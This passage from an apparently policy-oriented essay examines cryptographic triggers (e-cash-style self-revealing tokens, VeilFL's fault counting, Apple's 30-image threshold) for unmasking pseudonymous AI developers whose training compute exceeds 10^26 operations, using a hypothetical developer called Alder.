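Chaum and colleagues found two weaknesses in the first version of their scheme. A dishonest customer could tell a friendly second shop exactly what happened at the first, and both shops would then send the bank identical records. The bank would know that one shop was lying but could not trace the coin. To prevent this, Chaum and colleagues gave each shop its own fixed series of challenges. The bank could also frame an innocent customer, so its accusation would have had no legal value. In the improved version, customers sign the hidden values in their coins, and the bank inspects half of these values when it issues a coin. To prove double spending,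 the bank must produce at least one more value, which it can normally get only if the customer spent the coin twice.

### Tokens that name the customer past 10^26

For compute, the trigger should allow 100 uses and reveal the name at the next one. This scheme for Alder adapts the coin by replacing the straight line with a curve of degree 100:

T = I + s1 × R + s2 × R² + … + s100 × R^100 mod p

Alder picks the 100 secrets, and the registrar signs a commitment to them without seeing them. For every 10^24 operations, each cloud collects one token by sending Alder a new R and receiving T, with a proof that the point (R, T) lies on Alder's curve. The clouds pass the points to the regulator with their reports. Any 100 points are consistent with every possible identity, but 101 points determine the curve, whose height at zero is I. R can't be zero, because that point would reveal I at once. The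 prime must be far larger than 101, because a prime of 101 would leave only 100 usable values of R, too few to produce 101 different points.

Alder's run needs 120 tokens: 50 for compute from the first cloud, 40 for the second and 30 for the third. If the clouds collect each token after delivering the compute, the 101st arrives at midday on 16 May 2027, when the run's total compute is 1.02 × 10^26. If they collected tokens in advance, the 101st would arrive early on 14 May, at 9.9 × 10^25, and Alder would lose its anonymity before reaching the threshold.

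The regulator also has to know which points belong together, which it can tell from the tag that links Alder's reports. *Compact E-Cash* needs no such tag, because it gives the customer a wallet of, say, 100 coins that nobody can link to one another. A 101st payment has to reuse a coin's serial number, and the two payments with that number reveal the customer. In one version, the bank can then find all the customer's earlier payments without help from a trusted third party. Camenisch and colleagues point out that the scheme also works as a group signature with a limit on how often each member can sign. A regulator that used such a wallet would learn nothing about customers who stay below 10^26, not even their running totals.

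*Compact and Divisible E-Cash with Threshold Issuance* (2023) describes a wallet from which a user can spend several coins in one payment, so nobody would have to pay 50 tokens one at a time. To identify a double spender, the authority has to test the registered users one by one. The paper calls this a disadvantage, but it would hardly matter with only 20 customers to test.

The closest published parallel to a trigger based on total compute is Jarecki and Shmatikov's (2005) scheme for monitoring financial transactions, which encrypts all of a user's transactions in a category under one key. With each transaction, the user may have to reveal a share of that key, and larger transactions make this more likely. When the user's total reaches a threshold, the escrow agency automatically becomes able to read every transaction in that category and no others.

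The threshold is approximate because users reveal shares at random. Suppose Alder had a one-in-ten chance of revealing a share for every 10^23 operations, and 100 shares were enough to identify it. On average, Alder would become identifiable at 10^26 operations, but this could easily happen anywhere between 8 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26. Tokens give an exact count, so they are the better choice when there are only 100 of them.

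A mathematical trigger can work alongside the courts. *The Edge of Privacy*, by Jarecki, Lincoln and Shmatikov, proposes keeping records sealed unless they match a set pattern or a court issues a warrant. An earlier design, *Handcuffing Big Brother* (Jarecki and Shmatikov, 2004), aimed to keep transactions private even from a corrupt escrow agent, while still letting the agent find a particular user's transactions in response to a subpoena or warrant.

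#### Who has to enforce the tokens

The mathematics can unmask Alder only if Alder hands over its tokens. It has a strong incentive to stop after the hundredth, so each cloud must refuse to run a large job without them. A shop that accepts electronic cash checks the coins because the bank won't credit bad ones, but a cloud gets paid whether or not it collects tokens. If Cloud 3 waived the last 20 tokens, it would keep about $20 million of business and Alder would stay anonymous. The law would therefore have to impose fines on clouds for missing tokens, and inspectors would have to compare the number of tokens collected with the chip-hours invoiced.

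The registrar must also give each corporate group only one set of tokens. With two sets, a group could use 200 tokens, or 2 × 10^26 operations, without revealing its name. The clouds must use different challenges, because two identical points count as one. Each cloud could derive its challenges by hashing its own name with a serial number, much as Chaum and colleagues assigned fixed challenges to shops.

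Self-revealing tokens take a lot of effort to give the regulator names that cloud providers already know. If a provider can be trusted to collect the tokens, the law could instead require it to report the customer's name once the regulator says the total has passed 10^26. The tokens are worthwhile mainly if customers fear that officials will ask for names too early, or that a key-holder will refuse to act against a favored company.

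### Counting faults before naming anyone

The electronic coin makes no allowance for mistakes. In *How to Win the Clone Wars*, Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006) apply the same idea to logging in, letting each user log in anonymously n times per period. They add "glitch protection" for basically honest users. The service always detects a reused token, but the user stays anonymous unless they reuse tokens too often.

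VeilFL, the federated-learning system by Mishra and colleagues, takes this further. They argue that naming a member after one violation may be too harsh, because it can be an accident. But if members are fully anonymous, nobody can tell ten members with one violation each from one member with ten. VeilFL therefore links a member's violations first and identifies the member later:

1. Two servers, called aggregators, check each submission. A fault occurs if a member submits twice in one round, or if an update to the model exceeds a size limit.
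2. Both aggregators sign a record of the fault, and a public log checks the signatures.
3. A tracing committee opens the encrypted handle in the faulty submission. The log adds the fault to any others under the same handle, but nobody can look the handle up in the registrar's directory.
4. When the handle has q distinct faults, a second committee may convert it into the number under which the registrar lists the member.

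A missing signature or a check that doesn't finish doesn't count as a fault, and resending the same submission doesn't count as a duplicate. The committees never open accepted submissions, which stay anonymous and unlinkable even after the committees have identified the member for faults in other rounds.

The log can verify a duplicate by itself because both submissions are public. The size check depends on private data, so the log cannot repeat it and relies on the two aggregators' signatures instead.

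The cryptography adds little data and computing time. The public part of a submission takes 608 bytes, and VeilFL adds 1,248 bytes in all to what a member sends the two aggregators. On one laptop-class processor, enrolling took 2.07 milliseconds for the member and 0.77 for the registrar. Checking submissions in batches of 1,000 reduced the checking time per submission from about 3 milliseconds to 1.86. These figures exclude network delays, the size check and the training itself.

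The security proofs assume that the aggregators follow the protocol and do not collude, that the registrar is honest, and that everyone sees the same records in the log. They also assume that the two committees have no members in common and that corrupt members stay below the threshold in each. Members also need a network that hides where their submissions come from. Mishra and colleagues do not try to protect against someone who registers several times or lends out a credential, as a developer with shell companies would.

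VeilFL is a permissive trigger, because only the second committee's honesty prevents unmasking before q faults. Its first stage would add little for compute reports, since the regulator already links all of a customer's reports through the tag. Its requirement of several confirmed faults before anyone may ask for a name is more useful, but in a compute scheme the natural parties to confirm a fault are the cloud providers, which Alder pays.

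### Apple's threshold of 30 images

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to detect known images of child sexual abuse in its online photo storage. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) explains that it used secret sharing, the method that splits a key among several holders, but put the shares in the user's own uploads:

1. The user's phone computes a fingerprint of each photo and compares it with an encrypted list of known images. The phone cannot tell whether the photo matches.
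2. The phone uploads the photo with a "safety voucher", which contains the encrypted result and a low-resolution copy.
3. Once an account has more than a set number of matches, Apple's servers can open the vouchers for the matching photos, but no others.
4. An Apple employee looks at the copies. If they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports the user to a child-protection center. The user can appeal.

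Apple (2021) planned to start with a threshold of 30 matches. Its test of 100 million innocent photos found three false matches, but to be safe it assumed a rate of one in a million. It wanted the chance of wrongly flagging any account to be below one in a trillion. The threshold easily achieves this if errors are independent. A user with a million photos would have one false match on average, and the chance of 30 would be less than one in 10^32. Below the threshold, Apple could not count an account's matches, because phones would mix in fake vouchers.

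People can also cause false matches deliberately. *Bugs in our Pockets*, a 2021 critique by Susan Landau, Ronald Rivest and other researchers, reports that within 48 hours of the fingerprinting code's publication, anonymous programmers had made harmless images that matched the fingerprints of other images. Someone could send such images to a journalist to trigger a report. Apple planned to run a second, independent fingerprint check before its employees reviewed any images, and said it would not report anyone automatically.

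The critique also objects to a "thirty strikes and you're out" approach to child protection, because some alarms are far more serious than others. Its larger objection is that governments could order Apple to search for other material. Because the list of images has to stay secret, outsiders would struggle to notice additions. Apple planned to use only fingerprints supplied independently by organizations in at least two countries.

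Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). In a letter to a campaign group, Apple (2023) said it could not build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. It said that thieves might exploit the scanning and that governments might want it extended to other content, such as political activity. The letter also mentioned innocent people flagged by other companies' systems, but it didn't say that the threshold was too low. Even an error rate of one in a trillion would not limit what else the system might be used to find.

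A compute trigger can be more transparent than Apple's system because its conditions can be public and every customer can read them. But it protects less well against false triggers. Apple's threshold worked because 30 separate photos were very unlikely to produce false matches by chance. Alder's 120 tokens all depend on the same estimate that its chips deliver 40 percent of their rated speed, so collecting more tokens does not correct an error in that estimate. If the true figure is 30 percent, Alder has used only 9 × 10^25 operations, but the tokens still reveal its identity.

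Apple also already knew whose account it was. Its threshold protected only the photos, and employees checked the result before anything happened to the user. A self-revealing compute token would identify its holder without such a check.

### Which conditions a machine can establish

| Condition | Can a machine establish it? | Main uncertainty | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations above 10^26 | Yes, from the clouds' reports | Share of rated speed that chips deliver | Quickly, as training becomes more efficient |
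| Missing safety filing | Yes, if filings carry the pseudonym | Whether an unmatched filing is missing or only different | Slowly, when the law changes |
| Sanctions match | Partly, by the registrar | Similar names and hidden owners | Within days, as lists change |
| False workload declaration | No, it can only raise suspicion | Software errors, and whether the customer lied | As training methods change |
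| Serious incident | No | What happened, and whose model was involved | As the law's definition falls behind |

Total operations are an uncertain basis for a trigger, although they look ideal because they are a number. Alder's reported total of 1.2 × 10^26 could be anything from 9 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 if the chips deliver between 30 and 50 percent of their rated speed. A trigger that fires only when even the lowest estimate exceeds 10^26 would require a reported total above 1.33 × 10^26, so it would miss Alder.

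A fixed compute threshold also becomes a less reliable sign of exceptional capability over time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that training becomes about three times as efficient each year, and recommend revising thresholds regularly. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden's order set that threshold, would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later. Cheaper compute also lets more companies cross 10^26 with models that are no longer exceptional.

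A missing safety filing is easier to establish. A computer can check whether a document arrived by the deadline, but not whether it is any good. Matching a named filing to a pseudonym is harder, because the totals and dates may differ for innocent reasons. Alder could instead get a receipt for its filing and prove under its pseudonym that it holds one, without showing the name on it. The computer would then check for a receipt instead of comparing estimates, which would make a missing filing the most suitable of the five conditions for a mandatory trigger.

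Only the registrar can check for a sanctions match, because the regulator has no name to look up. The registrar can run the search every day, but companies share names, translators spell them differently, and the ownership tests change. A person should therefore confirm each match before anyone acts on it. The registrar can also withdraw the customer's credential, which stops the run without telling the regulator who the customer is.

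Falsely declaring a workload implies an intent to deceive, which no measurement can show. Seferis and Fist deliberately accept false alarms and expect a person to inspect whatever their method flags. A job's resemblance to training is therefore a reason to ask the cloud provider for more data, but a poor reason to unmask anyone automatically.

Serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, are the most urgent triggers but the hardest to automate, because somebody has to find out what happened and connect it to a pseudonym. If the model is already on sale, its developer is publicly known, so the escrow is irrelevant. If a cloud provider discovers that intruders have copied weights from an unknown customer's machines, it can warn the customer itself. In the remaining cases, a regulator urgently needs a name that nobody will give it, and a duty judge is better suited to these than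 an automatic rule.

### How many alarms would be false

When violations are rare, even a fairly accurate trigger will flag mostly innocent customers. Suppose 1,000 customers file pseudonymous reports, two of them are breaking the rules, and the trigger has a 1 percent chance of misclassifying each customer. It will probably catch both violators, but it will also flag about ten of the other 998. If unmasking were mandatory, the trigger would therefore unmask about five innocent customers for each guilty one.

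Repeating the test makes this worse, because an unmasking is permanent. If the regulator runs the test every quarter for three years and the errors are independent, it will flag about 113 innocent customers at least once.

There are several ways to reduce the number:

- Add a second test. If it also has a 1 percent error rate and its errors are independent, the ten false alarms fall to 0.1 and about 95 percent of the customers who fail both tests are guilty. Power readings might work as a second test. Another calculation from the same estimate of chip speed would not.
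- Wait for three faults, as VeilFL could. Over the 12 quarterly tests, the expected number of innocent customers unmasked falls from 113 to 0.2. But a guilty customer stays anonymous for at least six months after the first alarm, twice as long as Alder's run. If the errors come from a faulty meter, the third alarm is as wrong as the first.
- Apply the trigger only to the largest customers. If one of 20 is breaking the rules, the same test produces 0.19 false alarms for each real one, and a flagged customer is probably guilty.

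The last figure suggests that automatic triggers fit the few customers with runs above 10^26 better than the many with smaller runs. Unfortunately, those few also benefit least from a pseudonym, because the contents of their reports often identify them.

### Fixed rules or human judgment

The best argument for automatic triggers is that officials with discretion might use it unfairly. A regulator could unmask a company that has criticized the minister and overlook the same conduct by a company that employs a former colleague. A fixed rule treats both companies alike and lets customers work out in advance exactly how to keep their anonymity. It also works when the key-holder is slow, underfunded or afraid of a powerful developer.

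Predictability helps evaders too. A developer who knows that the 101st token reveals its name can stop at 100 and continue in a country outside the scheme. Rules also cannot account for facts their drafters did not foresee. Tokens do not show whether 1.2 × 10^26 operations were one run or four unrelated runs of 3 × 10^25. They also do not show whether Alder has already declared its model, so the regulator would learn its name either way.

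The main argument for human judgment is that wrongly revealing a name is harder to correct than wrongly withholding it. If a key-holder wrongly refuses to open a report, the regulator can come back the next week with better evidence, and in an emergency it can ask the cloud providers to pause the run. If a trigger wrongly reveals Alder's name, the officials will still know it after the mistake is found. This favors human review wherever the condition is uncertain, as every condition in the table is except a missing receipt.

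A mandatory trigger with a delay would combine some of the advantages of both. On 28 June, the regulator's system would find that no receipt exists for K7Q2-94TM-XB31 and send notice through all three clouds. The customer would have 14 days to produce a receipt or ask a judge to stop the unmasking. If it did neither, the key-holder would have to open the report on 12 July, whatever the minister preferred. No official or judge would have to start the process, and a customer with a good explanation could still prevent the unmasking. But a message can go astray, as Alder's did in the warrant example, so the clouds should have to confirm that someone in the customer's legal department has received it.

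Self-revealing tokens are defensible only where the law already entitles the regulator to the name. If all developers above 10^26 must report under their own names, the tokens reveal nothing that an honest developer hasn't already disclosed, and they let the regulator identify a hidden developer without anyone's permission. Even then, the scheme should allow a margin for uncertainty about chip speed, perhaps by setting the limit at 135 tokens. Alder's 120 tokens would then not reveal its name, and the regulator would need another way to get it.

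### Who may change a trigger

Thresholds need regular revision, so someone must have the power to change them. That power can undo every other protection, because with about 20 customers, even a rule written in general terms can single out one of them. For example, a trigger for "more than 1.1 × 10^26 operations spread over exactly three clouds" might apply only to Alder.

The legislature should therefore decide which conditions can lead to unmasking and what process follows. It could let the regulator adjust the numbers in those conditions within a fixed range, after public consultation. Apple's plan similarly let the company change its threshold as it learned more about errors, but only if the chance of wrongly flagging an account stayed at or below one in a trillion. Apple also promised to publish the threshold for each software version, and users could check it on their own devices.

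A change to the unmasking conditions should normally apply only to later reports. Otherwise a company that accepted one set of conditions in 2027 could lose its anonymity under another set in 2029, and officials could search the database for someone to catch and then write a trigger to fit. An honest key-holder can apply the old conditions if each signed report states them. In VeilFL, changing q resets the count of faults to zero, as replacing a committee does. Replacing the registrar's signing key or the limits on updates does not have to reset the count.

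Self-revealing tokens enforce this without anyone's cooperation. Suppose the government halves the limit to 5 × 10^25 after Alder has handed over 60 tokens from its old set. Sixty points on a curve of degree 100 still reveal nothing, and a new law can't change that. The fixed threshold is also a problem if the original limit was too low. Once the regulator has 101 points, it can calculate the name even if the legislature has since raised the limit to 200 tokens.

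The new limit of 50 tokens would apply when the registrar issues the next set. But Alder could hide the whole run by using 70 old tokens before the change and 50 new ones after it. The clouds can prevent this by requiring a run to continue with the tokens it started with, but they would have to recognize a job that stops on the last day of the old set and resumes from saved weights the next day.

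If the scheme also includes an ordinary escrow key, the regulator can still seek a warrant to unmask an old report, for example when new evidence suggests that a harmless-looking run from 2027 produced a dangerous model. With self-revealing tokens alone, a customer who stopped at 100 would stay anonymous however strong the evidence became, unless a cloud provider disclosed the customer's name.
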